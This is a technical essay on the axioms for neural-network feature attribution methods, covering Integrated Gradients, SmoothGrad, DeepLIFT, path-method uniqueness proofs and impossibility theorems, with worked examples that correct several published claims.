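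The matrix lists the plain gradient, gradient times input and SmoothGrad as failing symmetry, but the first two satisfy it. If a function is symmetric in two features and their values are equal, its derivatives with respect to them are equal. SmoothGrad also satisfies symmetry if the noise has the same distribution for every feature and the number of noisy copies is large.

Gradients and SmoothGrad satisfy linearity only if they keep their signs. Simonyan and colleagues used absolute values for their maps, which violates linearity because $F$ and $-F$ then receive the same attributions instead of opposite ones. Grad-CAM similarly violates it by setting negative totals to zero, although the matrix lists Grad-CAM as linear.

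Sundararajan and colleagues also overrated relevance propagation when they suggested that it solves the problem of flat regions. In their own saturation example, the hidden unit's activation is 0 at $x = 2$, so it contributes nothing to the output, and neither the unit nor $x$ receives any relevance. SmoothGrad does slightly better there. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, a few noisy copies fall below 1, and the average gradient is about 0.02. At the top of a symmetrical peak, however, the upward and downward slopes cancel, so SmoothGrad's attribution is zero regardless of the peak's height.

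Most of these failures come from biases. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles the output, so the gradient is constant from zero to the input. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline then equals gradient times input. Ancona and colleagues proved that DeepLIFT and relevance propagation also give the same values in this case. These methods then all satisfy the six axioms. Real networks usually have biases, and some have other complications. For example, *XAI for Transformers* (2022) found that gradient times input significantly breaks conservation in two components of the transformer, the architecture behind large language models.

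The table below covers ReLU networks with biases, using a zero baseline and the signed versions of the gradient and SmoothGrad. The linearity entries exclude inputs where a denominator is zero. "No" means that at least one such network violates the axiom, and an asterisk marks an entry that contradicts Sarpong and Commey's matrix.

| Method | Sensitivity (a) | Sensitivity (b) | Implementation invariance | Completeness | Linearity | Symmetry |
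|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes* |
| Gradient times input | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes* |
| Integrated Gradients | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale rule) | yes | no* | no* | yes | yes | no* |
| Relevance propagation, biases in the denominator | no | yes | yes | no* | yes | yes* |
| Relevance propagation, biases left out | no | no | no | no* | yes | no |
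| Grad-CAM | no | no | no | no | no* | no |
| SmoothGrad | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes* |

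## Do the axioms fit together, and do they single out one method?

Of the methods compared so far, only Integrated Gradients satisfies all six axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues wrongly claimed that no other method of its kind could, which would have left an analyst who accepted the axioms with only one choice. Later authors proved corrected versions of the claim using stronger axioms.

### The claim of 2017

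The argument starts from a wider family of methods. A path method replaces the straight line of Integrated Gradients with any path $\gamma$ from baseline to input:

$$A_i^{\gamma}(F, x, x') = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\bigl(\gamma(t)\bigr)\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt.$$

Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness together. They cited a theorem on cost sharing by Eric Friedman instead of proving this themselves. They then argued that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry.

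Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged one exception, averaging over several paths. The Shapley–Shubik method, also from cost sharing, switches the features from their baseline values to their input values one at a time and averages the results over every possible order. Take $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,3)$. Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ the whole output of 1, because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the line. Shapley–Shubik gives each feature ½, because the output rises only when the last feature switches, and each feature is last in one of the two orders. Sundararajan and colleagues called a preference between these answers "somewhat subjective". They objected mainly to the amount of computation Shapley–Shubik requires, since an image of 10,000 pixels has 10,000! orders.

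### Two counterexamples

Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, found that Friedman's theorem on cost sharing does not carry over to neural networks. The theorem assumes that costs never fall when somebody demands more, and that nobody is charged a negative amount. In a neural network, a feature can lower the score, and its attribution should then be negative. Without Friedman's assumptions, nothing excludes integration paths that double back.

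Their counterexample uses $F = x_1 x_2$, a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,0)$. The path goes from $(0,0)$ to $(0,1)$, then to $(1,1)$, then to $(1,0)$. Raising $x_2$ has no effect while $x_1$ is 0. Raising $x_1$ then increases the output to 1, and lowering $x_2$ returns it to 0. So $x_1$ gets an attribution of 1 and $x_2$ gets −1. These sum to 0, which is the change in output, and the method also satisfies the other three axioms. But on a monotone path, where no feature reverses direction, $x_2$ would stay at 0 and both attributions would be 0. Friedman's theorem describes only averages over monotone paths, so the four axioms allow more methods than it covers. Lundstrom and colleagues leave open whether the axioms also allow methods that do not use paths at all.

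Detours also affect whether completeness implies sensitivity (a). Sundararajan and colleagues derived sensitivity (a) from completeness, but Lundstrom and colleagues point out that the derivation holds only if unchanged features receive zero attribution. For example, take $F = x_1(1 - x_2)$ and the same detour. Only $x_1$ differs between baseline and input, and the output rises from 0 to 1. But $x_1$ changes while $x_2$ is 1, when changing $x_1$ has no effect on the output, so all the attribution goes to $x_2$.

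The argument about symmetry has a gap as well, as Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, showed. The symmetry axiom applies only if two features have equal baseline values and equal input values. In that case they must stay equal along the whole path, but in all other cases the path may curve. The path that Lerma and Lucas offer as an example is not always monotone, although they describe it as such. Between $(0,0)$ and $(1,3)$, for instance, $x_1$ first drops below 0. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give a path without this defect:

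$$\gamma_i(t) = x'_i + (x_i - x'_i)\,t^{(x_i - x'_i)^2}.$$

Features with the same baseline and input values get the same exponent and move together, so the method preserves symmetry. For $x_1 x_2$ with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1, \tfrac12)$, the exponents are 1 and ¼. Because $x_2$ rises early, $x_1$ gets an attribution of 0.4 and $x_2$ gets 0.1, while Integrated Gradients gives 0.25 to each.

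Lerma and Lucas admit that their counterexample is artificial and still consider straight lines the simplest choice. Curved paths do have practical uses, however. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) adapts the path to the model to reduce noise, and includes a proof that the method preserves symmetry. The method loses linearity, because attributions computed along different paths for two models need not add up to the attributions for the sum of the models.

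### The axioms that repair the claim

Lundstrom and colleagues excluded detours with an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no feature may receive a negative attribution if the output never falls when any feature moves from its baseline value towards its input value. In the first counterexample, the output is 0 everywhere between baseline and input, so the attribution of −1 violates the axiom.

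For smooth functions, a method satisfies completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b) and non-decreasing positivity exactly when it is an average of monotone path methods. The proof adds to $F$ a linear function steep enough to make the sum non-decreasing, applies Friedman's theorem to the sum, and uses linearity to subtract the added part. Many methods satisfy all four axioms, including Shapley–Shubik.

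To narrow the family down to one method, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn draw on several further axioms. Affine scale invariance requires that attributions do not depend on units such as Fahrenheit or Celsius. If $T$ replaces one feature $x_i$ by $cx_i + d$, with $c \neq 0$, then

$$A(F, x, x') = A\bigl(F \circ T^{-1},\, T(x),\, T(x')\bigr).$$

The curved path above violates this axiom. If the analyst measures $x_2$ in units half as large, its value at the input becomes 1, both exponents become 1, and the attributions change from 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.25 each.

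Proportionality requires that when a model depends only on the sum of its features and the baseline is zero, each feature's attribution is proportional to its value. Suppose the cost for the two towns that need 3 and 1 units of water is now the cube of their total, which is 64. Integrated Gradients assigns them 48 and 16, in the ratio 3 to 1. Shapley–Shubik assigns them 45 and 19, so the axiom excludes it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality looks more natural for sharing costs than for explaining models.

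Symmetric monotonicity compares attributions per unit of change, across features and even across models. If feature $i$ affects $F$ at most as strongly as feature $j$ affects $G$, then $i$ may not receive more per unit:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} \le \frac{\partial G}{\partial x_j} \text{ everywhere between } x' \text{ and } x \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{A_i(F, x, x')}{x_i - x'_i} \le \frac{A_j(G, x, x')}{x_j - x'_j}.$$

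Features that do not change must receive 0. This axiom is powerful, as $F = x_1^2 x_2$ shows, with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,1)$. The derivative of $F$ with respect to $x_2$ is $x_1^2$, which is also the derivative of $G = x_1^3/3$ with respect to $x_1$. Since $G$ uses only $x_1$, completeness and sensitivity (b) give $x_1$ the whole change of ⅓. Equal derivatives satisfy the axiom's condition in both directions, so $x_2$ must also receive ⅓ in $F$, which leaves ⅔ for $x_1$. Repeating this step determines the attributions for every product of powers, and linearity extends the result to every polynomial. Polynomials can approximate the derivatives of any smooth function, so the axioms allow only one method for smooth functions.

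A last way to single out one method starts from monomials, which are products of powers of the features. When features are measured from the baseline, Integrated Gradients divides a monomial among them in proportion to their exponents. For $x_1^{100} x_2$, it gives $x_1$ a share of 100/101, while Shapley–Shubik gives each feature half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider the Integrated Gradients division fairer because $x_1$ enters the product 100 times. But setting either feature to 0 removes the whole output, which is a reason to divide it equally.

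Each row of the table lists requirements that only Integrated Gradients satisfies together.

| Route | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Path | A single monotone path, affine scale invariance, symmetry |
| Proportionality | Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality |
| Monotonicity | Completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b), symmetric monotonicity |
| Monomials | Shares in proportion to the exponents; attributions for a function's Taylor polynomials converge to those for the function |

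The route through monomials covers only analytic functions, which equal their Taylor series near each point, so it excludes ReLU networks. The other three extend to ReLU networks. Extending the symmetric monotonicity route requires either adding non-decreasing positivity or replacing the derivatives with small finite differences.

### Why only the straight line survives

In the proof for the path route, affine scale invariance lets the analyst rescale every feature that changes so that it runs from 0 to 1. Features that do not change stay constant on a monotone path and receive zero attribution. The rescaled features all start at the same value and end at the same value, so the symmetry axiom applies to every pair of them.

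Suppose that two features, $i$ and $j$, do not move together. Then there is a stretch of the path on which one is ahead, say $\gamma_i > \gamma_j$, and the two are equal at its ends, first at a value $p$ and later at a larger value $q$. Consider the function that equals $x_i x_j$ but never goes below $p^2$ or above $q^2$. It treats the two features alike, and its output changes only on this stretch. The attributions are

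$$A_i = \int \gamma_j\,d\gamma_i < \int \gamma_i\,d\gamma_i = \frac{q^2 - p^2}{2} = \int \gamma_j\,d\gamma_j < \int \gamma_i\,d\gamma_j = A_j.$$

The feature that is ahead receives less attribution, which violates symmetry. All features must therefore move together, along the diagonal from $(0, \ldots, 0)$ to $(1, \ldots, 1)$. Undoing the rescaling turns the diagonal into the straight line from baseline to input.

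Lerma and Lucas note that for the plain product $x_1 x_2$, the two attributions are the areas under and above the path. An S-shaped path can make these areas equal, so the plain product would not detect it. The limited product can, because it isolates one bend at a time.

### What the axioms leave open

All these results apply only where the integral exists, which excludes $\max(x_1, x_2)$ on the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. Software still returns an answer there, usually by setting the slope of a ReLU at 0 to 0. The whole output then goes to $x_2$ if the programmer writes the maximum as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + x_2$, but to $x_1$ if the programmer writes it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) + x_1$. The software therefore violates both symmetry and implementation invariance. Replacing each ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use for other purposes, gives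 ½ to each feature in both versions.

The baseline is a more common source of disagreement, because every route in the table assumes that it has already been chosen. For $f = x_1 x_2$ at $(1,1)$, Integrated Gradients attributes ½ to each feature with a baseline of $(0,0)$. With a baseline of $(1,0)$, only $x_2$ changes, so the attributions are 0 and 1. The output rises by 1 in both cases, and all the axioms hold. As with the lender's model, the two comparisons answer different questions, and the axioms give no reason to prefer either.

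The analyst also has to choose a scale for each feature. Affine scale invariance guarantees that attributions stay the same when income is converted from dollars to thousands of dollars, but not when it is replaced by its logarithm. A straight path on the logarithmic scale is curved on the dollar scale, so the attributions can differ. For $x_1 x_2$ with a baseline of $(1,1)$ and an input of $(4,2)$, they are 4.5 and 2.5 on the original scale, and about 4.67 and 2.33 on a logarithmic one.

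### Requirements that contradict each other

It would be convenient to do without the baseline, but completeness stands in the way. Suppose a method's attributions $a_i(x)$ depend on the model and the input but not on the baseline, as the plain gradient does. Completeness for every baseline would require

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i(x) = F(x) - F(x') \quad \text{for all } x'.$$

The left-hand side is the same for every $x'$, so $F(x')$ must be too, and the equation can hold only for a constant model. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) avoids the problem by requiring completeness for just one baseline, fixed in advance.

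Dropping the baseline and requiring the attributions to add up to $F(x)$ conflicts with sensitivity (b). A model that always returns 5 depends on no feature, so sensitivity (b) sets every attribution to 0, and the total is 0 instead of 5. Bias terms break conservation in relevance propagation for the same reason.

Stronger forms of symmetry also fail. One such form would require equal attributions for two features that the model treats alike, even when their values differ. Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider a model that counts how many of two features are at least 0. With a baseline where both are negative, completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b) together give attributions of 1 and 0 at $(1, -1)$, while the stronger symmetry would require ½ each.

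### Local slopes against total contributions

A ReLU network divides the input space into regions, and within each region it computes a linear function $w^\top x + b$. In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) propose weak dependence, the requirement that a saliency map depend only on the $w$ and $b$ of the region that contains the input. The plain gradient satisfies this requirement because it equals $w$ throughout the region.

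Attributions cannot satisfy both completeness and weak dependence. Completeness requires their sum to change with the output, which varies within a region unless $w$ is zero, but weak dependence keeps the attributions fixed there. Srinivas and Fleuret prove a broader conflict. Their version of completeness requires only that some formula, not necessarily a sum, can recover the output from the map and the input, or the change in output from the input, the baseline and their maps. Recoverability is a clearer name for this property here. The weights of a linear model satisfy it, since $w^\top(x - x')$ is the change in output.

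The conflict arises when the input and the baseline lie in different regions. For example, $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ and $5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(5 - x)$ both have a slope of 1 at the baseline $x = 0$ and a slope of 0 at $x = 6$. But the first rises by 1 between these points and the second by 5, so no formula can recover the change from the slopes. The general proof is that with $D$ features, a region has $D + 1$ parameters but a map has only $D$ numbers, so different functions must share a map. This argument requires the map to vary continuously with the parameters, because otherwise one number could encode two by interleaving their digits. The conflict disappears if the network has no biases, or if the input and the baseline lie in the same region.

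Srinivas and Fleuret think that Integrated Gradients therefore gives counterintuitive results. In their example, a function equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both features are at most 1, $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1, and 0 otherwise. With a baseline of zero, the attributions to $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 2.5 and 3.5 at $(1.5, 1.5)$, but 10 and 6 at $(4, 4)$. The ranking reverses, although $x_1$ has the steeper slope at both points.

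No ReLU network computes this function, because it jumps. But the following network matches it in both linear regions and has the same attributions:

$$x_1 + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) \;+\; 3x_2 - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 1).$$

Here each feature has its own curve, and its attribution is the value of that curve. At $(1.5, 1.5)$, the first feature has added 2.5 and the second 3.5, so the reversal is not an error. Integrated Gradients measures how much each feature has contributed between the baseline and the input, while the slope measures the effect of a further small change. An applicant needs the contributions to understand why a score is low and the slopes to decide what to change next.

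Srinivas and Fleuret escape the conflict by attributing to the biases as well as the inputs. In a ReLU network, doubling the input and all the biases $b_k$ doubles the output, and it follows that

$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_k b_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_k}.$$

The full-gradients are the input gradients together with the bias terms. They are constant within a region and, together with $x$, recover the output exactly without a baseline. In the saturation example $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, the bias of the output unit receives the whole output of 1, while the input and the other bias receive nothing.

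This solves the mathematical problem but doesn't solve the applicant's problem. If a score has stopped rising with income, the full-gradients assign credit to a constant inside the network and still assign none to income. The bias terms also depend on how a programmer builds the network, because two networks that compute the same function can have their biases in different units. The picture that users see, called FullGrad, is only an approximation, made by taking absolute values, rescaling them, and adding the maps of many layers into one number per pixel. Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge that their impossibility result again applies to such a map.

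### How far do the axioms determine the answer?

Taimeskhanov and Garreau argue that completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b), which they call simply sensitivity, are too restrictive, because they force every method towards gradient times input. Their argument approximates a smooth model by its tangent at a point $x_0$:

$$f(z) = f(x_0) + \sum_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x_0)\,(z_j - x_{0,j}) + R(z).$$

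Linearity lets them attribute each part separately. The constant part uses no feature, so it contributes nothing. Each term of the sum uses a single feature, so that feature must receive the term's whole change. This gives

$$A_j(f, x, x') = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x_0)\,(x_j - x'_j) + A_j(R, x, x').$$

With $x_0 = x$ and a zero baseline, the first part is gradient times input. The rest depends on how curved the model is. Let $M$ be the largest curvature of $f$ (measured by the operator norm of its matrix of second derivatives) over inputs whose $d$ features all lie between 0 and 1. If changing a model's output by at most $\varepsilon$ changes the attributions by at most $L\varepsilon$, the rest has length at most $LdM/2$.

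Integrated Gradients does not meet that last condition. The function $\varepsilon \sin(k(x_1 - x_2))$ never exceeds $\varepsilon$, but between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ its attributions are $\varepsilon k$ and $-\varepsilon k$, which grow without limit as $k$ increases. A direct calculation shows that the conclusion still holds for Integrated Gradients. Along the straight line, the gradient differs from its value at the input by at most $M$ times the distance from the input, so averaging over the line gives an error of at most $M\sqrt{d}/2$. The function $x_1 x_2$ reaches this bound at $(1,1)$, where gradient times input gives 1 and 1, Integrated Gradients gives ½ and ½, and the difference has length $\sqrt{2}/2$.

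Methods that satisfy the axioms must therefore agree on models that are almost linear, which is hardly a defect, but the bound allows them to differ greatly on strongly curved models. Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest extending the theorem to ReLU networks by smoothing the kinks, but as the smoothing shrinks, the curvature at a kink grows without limit and the bound becomes useless. In the saturation example, gradient times input gives 0 where completeness requires 1.

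Their alternative keeps only linearity and builds up from very simple models. An indicator function returns 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. The analyst first decides what attributions each box should receive. A weighted sum of small boxes can approximate any continuous model, so linearity, together with a continuity condition, then determines the attributions for the whole model. They take the form of a weighted average of the model's outputs, with a weighting $\mu_{j,x}$ that the analyst's choice fixes (the weights may be negative and need not add up to 1):

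$$A_j(f, x) = \int f(y)\,d\mu_{j,x}(y).$$

In the two-feature example, a box gives credit to feature 1 if $x_1$ lies within the box's range for that feature. The credit is proportional to the box's width along feature 2. The attribution for $x_1$ is then the model's average output when $x_1$ keeps its value and $x_2$ varies evenly from 0 to 1. Statisticians call this quantity partial dependence.

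The freedom allows a method to give credit to inputs the model doesn't use. For the model $f = x_1$ at $(1,1)$, this choice gives 1 to $x_1$ and ½ to $x_2$. A lender who used it could report that an applicant's postcode contributed to a score that doesn't depend on it. Other weightings would avoid this, but the analyst would then have to justify the weighting instead of the axioms.

### Is a strong set of axioms a merit?

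Lundstrom and Razaviyayn value their results for singling out one method, but they think a single best method is unlikely to exist. In cost sharing, economists have proved that no method has every desirable property. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn therefore read the less common axioms as describing when Integrated Gradients is preferable. Sarpong and Commey similarly argue that choosing a method means choosing which axioms to keep.

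The reason for each axiom matters more than the strength of the axiom set. Completeness and sensitivity (b) are easy to defend for an insurance premium. Proportionality is harder to defend for an image classifier, because few people have a prior view on how to divide credit among pixels. If an analyst adopts proportionality only to get a unique answer, the uniqueness is no evidence that the answer is right.

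The general requirement of faithfulness does not single out one method either. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1,3)$, Integrated Gradients and Shapley–Shubik both describe the model correctly. Integrated Gradients shows which feature limited the output along the line from the baseline to the input, while Shapley–Shubik shows that the output needed both features.

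## Does obeying the axioms make an attribution informative?

People usually read an attribution to find out how the model would respond if a feature changed. A rejected applicant wants to know whether a higher income would raise the score, and a hospital wants to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that an attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity may answer such questions no better than random guessing.

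### One attribution, opposite behaviour

Suppose a model predicts the extra yield of a crop from the dose of fertiliser, $x$. The prediction is 0 without fertiliser, rises in a straight line to 2 at a dose of 0.8, and then falls, reaching 1 at a dose of 1:

$$f(x) = 2.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 7.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.8).$$

With no fertiliser as the baseline, completeness alone determines that the attribution for a dose of 1 is $f(1) - f(0) = +1$. But the slope at that dose is −5, so a farmer who takes the positive attribution as advice to add more will lose yield. The attribution is still correct, because a dose of 1 does produce 1 more than no fertiliser.

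The simpler model $g(x) = x$ also has an attribution of +1 at a dose of 1, but under $g$ adding more does help. A farmer who sees only the attribution can't tell which of the two models produced it. Two models can also make the same predictions around a dose and have different attributions there. The model $6 - 5x$ matches $f$ at every dose from 0.8 upwards, but its attribution at a dose of 1 is −5.

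An attribution of zero is just as ambiguous. The function $x(x-1)$ is 0 at both $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, so its attribution is 0, although its slope at 1 is 1. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a doubtful conclusion in a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials, where Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival.

### The theorem

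Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's problem as a choice between two hypotheses. Fix one feature $j$ and a radius $\delta$. Under the first hypothesis, the output follows a curve $g^{(0)}$ while the feature stays within $\delta$ of its present value, and under the second it follows $g^{(1)}$. Let $\mathcal{F}^{(0)}$ and $\mathcal{F}^{(1)}$ be the sets of models that fit each hypothesis. The user sees only the attributions $A(F, x, x')$ and applies some rule $h$, which turns them into a probability of choosing the second hypothesis. Two numbers measure how good the rule is:

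$$\mathrm{Spec}(h) = \inf_{F \in \mathcal{F}^{(0)}} \bigl[1 - h(A(F, x, x'))\bigr], \qquad \mathrm{Sens}(h) = \inf_{F \in \mathcal{F}^{(1)}} h(A(F, x, x')).$$

The symbol inf stands for the lowest value over all models in the set. Specificity is therefore the user's guaranteed chance of being right when the first hypothesis is true, and sensitivity is the guaranteed chance when the second is true. (This sensitivity comes from medical testing and is unrelated to the axioms of the same name.) A perfect rule scores 1 on both. A user who ignores the attributions and picks the second hypothesis with probability $\tau$ has a specificity of $1 - \tau$ and a sensitivity of $\tau$. The theorem is that no rule based on a complete and linear method can beat this:

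$$\mathrm{Spec}(h) \le 1 - \mathrm{Sens}(h).$$

Their definitions of completeness and linearity differ slightly from those of Sundararajan and colleagues. The baseline may be a collection of inputs, in which case completeness uses the average output over the collection. Completeness therefore also covers SHAP, a popular method that averages over orders like Shapley–Shubik but usually takes its baselines from the training data. Linearity here applies only to additive models, and it requires a feature's attribution to be the same as if its curve were the whole model. Completeness, sensitivity (b) and the usual linearity axiom together imply this property.

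The theorem needs two assumptions. First, at least part of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about. A farmer who compares a dose of 1 with a dose of 0.95 gets an attribution of −0.25, which has the right sign because both doses lie on the falling stretch. Second, the class of possible models must include models that follow either hypothesis near the input and straight lines elsewhere. Sufficiently large ReLU networks meet this condition, but linear models do not, and attributions work well for them. If the lender's model is linear and an income of 4 contributes +8 against a baseline of zero, the slope for income must be 2.

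The proof generalises the fertiliser example. Take a model that depends only on feature $j$ and follows a curve $g$ near the input. By completeness, the feature's attribution is

$$g(x_j) - F(x').$$

The baseline lies outside the neighbourhood, so the hypothesis puts no restriction on $F(x')$. We can therefore obtain any attribution $\phi$ by drawing a straight line from the edge of the neighbourhood to a height of $g(x_j) - \phi$ at the baseline. Extending both $g^{(0)}$ and $g^{(1)}$ this way gives two models with the same attribution, $\phi$ for feature $j$ and 0 for every other feature. Any rule responds to both with the same probability $p$, so its specificity is at most $1 - p$ and its sensitivity at most $p$.

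Completeness and linearity are compatible, since Bilodeau and colleagues prove that Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy both. Their theorem limits what a user can infer from methods that satisfy these axioms. Sarpong and Commey misdescribe it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, and conclude that methods must disagree. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a different result, about rankings of correlated features. When several models fit the data equally well but rank such features differently, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete ("complete" here describes the ranking, not the sum of the attributions). Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem does not require correlated features and concerns the explanation of a single trained model.

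### How often do attributions mislead?

A guarantee about the worst model would matter little if misleading cases were rare. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore calculated an error rate for the curves $ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They report that if the average of $x^n$ over the baseline lies between ½ and 1, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs for between a quarter and a half of the curves. Their proof also requires the average of $x$ over the baseline to be 0, which their statement of the result omits. For example, with $n = 2$ and a baseline split equally between −0.9 and 0.9, the attribution is $0.19a - 1$ and the slope is $2a - 1$, and their signs differ for about 31% of the curves. With a single baseline at 0, the signs differ for 15%.

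They also tested trained networks, which might behave better than the theorem implies. They used five standard tabular datasets, covering wine origin, credit approval, chess, proteins in *E. coli* and the age of abalone, and three standard sets of small images (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). On each dataset they trained ten networks from different random seeds and explained 20 test examples. Average accuracy ranged from 80% on credit approval to 100% on wine. To find the right answers, they made 20 copies of each example, changed one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and ran the network on the copies.

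The first task was recourse, which means advising someone how to change an input to get a better output. The correct advice was to raise or lower the feature, whichever gave the higher average output, and the rule advised raising it if its attribution exceeded a threshold. The second task was to detect whether the network relied on a feature it should ignore. The correct answer was yes if the output varied more than it did in 80% of 100 comparison examples, and the rule applied a threshold to the attribution's absolute value. For each task, 40 thresholds were tried, and correct detections were plotted against false alarms.

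SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing on almost every dataset and task. Three local methods, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, and LIME (which fits a simple linear model to outputs near the input), did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but not in many other cases. On the image datasets, every method was comparable to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues published these results as curves without summary numbers, so readers have to judge the size of the differences by eye.

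The recourse results are weaker evidence than they look, because the rule would fail even for a linear model. Suppose $F = 2x$ and the baseline is the average value, 0. Raising $x$ always helps, but an example with $x = -1$ has an attribution of −2, so a user following the rule would lower it. If a feature is below its average in half the examples, the rule is right only half the time. A user could avoid this error by dividing the attribution by the feature's value minus its baseline. The problem affects SHAP, whose baselines came from the training data, and Integrated Gradients with the average as its baseline. It does not affect Integrated Gradients with every feature's minimum as the baseline, because no feature can be below its minimum. That version generally did better, though its curves too were often near the guessing line.

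The image results are limited because each test changed a single pixel, while people who look at a heat map usually care about regions. Most of an MNIST picture is also black, and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives black pixels an attribution of 0 regardless of the slope. The first assumption fails for those pixels, so their results don't test the theorem.

### Gradients and repeated queries

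The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it. Bilodeau and colleagues describe a task in which the user wants to know whether the output changes by at most $\delta\varepsilon/2$ or by more than $\delta\varepsilon$ within a radius $\delta$. They state that for a small enough $\delta$, a rule based on the gradient always answers correctly, with a specificity and a sensitivity of 1.

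In the proof, $\delta$ depends on the model, but the claim requires one $\delta$ for all models. A function can be flat at the input and rise steeply just beyond it, and its gradient at the input is then the same as a constant function's. The claim becomes true if no model's slope can change faster than some rate $\beta$, because any $\delta$ up to $\varepsilon/2\beta$ is then small enough. Integrated Gradients can still fail under this restriction. With a baseline of 0, it assigns an attribution of 0 at $x = 1$ to both the constant function 0 and $x(x-1)$, although their gradients there are 0 and 1.

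A more direct approach is to change the feature and run the model again. Suppose the output either stays at 0 throughout an interval of length $\delta$ or reaches at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere in it, and the slope never exceeds $L$. An output that reaches $\varepsilon$ well inside the interval must be above 0 for a stretch of at least $2\varepsilon/L$. The user tries $n$ random values and reports a dependence if any of them gives an output other than 0. This rule never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

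$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

(If the output peaks at the edge of the interval, each query has only half the chance of success.) With a slope limit of 1, a 5% change in the feature and a 1% change in the output, five queries detect a dependence on one feature more than 90% of the time. By comparison, Bilodeau and colleagues used 20 gradient evaluations for each Integrated Gradients attribution, although those cover all the features at once. The number of queries needed rises steeply when features may act together. For ten watermark pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that reaching a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 evaluations.

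### When does an explanation rule anything out?

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask a broader question that does not depend on a particular pair of hypotheses. The user knows that the model belongs to some class $\mathcal{F}$. After seeing the prediction and then the explanation $E(f, x)$, the user can narrow the class twice:

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x) = f(x)\}, \qquad \mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : E(g, x) = E(f, x)\}.$$

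They then draw a random sample of other inputs. The explanation is informative if, with positive probability, some combination of outputs on the sample is possible in the first set but not in the second. Otherwise, it rules out no behaviour that the user could observe on any finite sample.

Gradients are informative by this definition for linear models, since the gradient and one prediction determine the whole function. They stop being informative if the model may also have wiggles, however small, because reshaping the function in a tiny region around the input can give it any gradient there without changing its output at the sampled points. The same argument covers all differentiable functions, even those with a limit on their slope. Gradients become informative again if there is also a limit on how fast the slope can change, and adding this condition corrects Bilodeau and colleagues' claim.

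Günther and colleagues found the same pattern for SHAP. It is informative for decision trees of limited depth but uninformative when the depth is unlimited. It is also uninformative for additive models whose curves are trees of unlimited depth, even though it gives each curve's value correctly, relative to the curve's average. They do not prove a theorem for Integrated Gradients, but their argument extends to it when there are several features, because the method uses only the line from baseline to input, which a random sample will almost surely miss.

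This requirement is stricter than faithfulness. An "explanation" that just repeats the model's prediction is perfectly faithful but adds nothing. Even an informative explanation may be of little use, because it only has to exclude some behaviour in a tiny region to qualify.

Collecting more explanations does not help either, as long as the number is finite. This conclusion depends on a demanding standard, that an explanation is informative only if it rules out some behaviour with certainty. An engineer might reasonably infer a trend from a thousand gradients that all point the same way. Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic arguments to future work and accept that uninformative explanations can still help with debugging and exploration. For high-stakes decisions, they recommend supplying extra information with the explanation, such as a limit on the model's complexity.

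### Each method has its own neighbourhood

The attribution of +1 in the fertiliser example is a good answer to another question. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular methods all approximate the model by a simpler function, usually a linear one. Each method looks for the function $g$ in a simple class $\mathcal{G}$ that best matches $f$ over random changes $\xi$ to the input:

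$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\ell(f, g, x, \xi).$$

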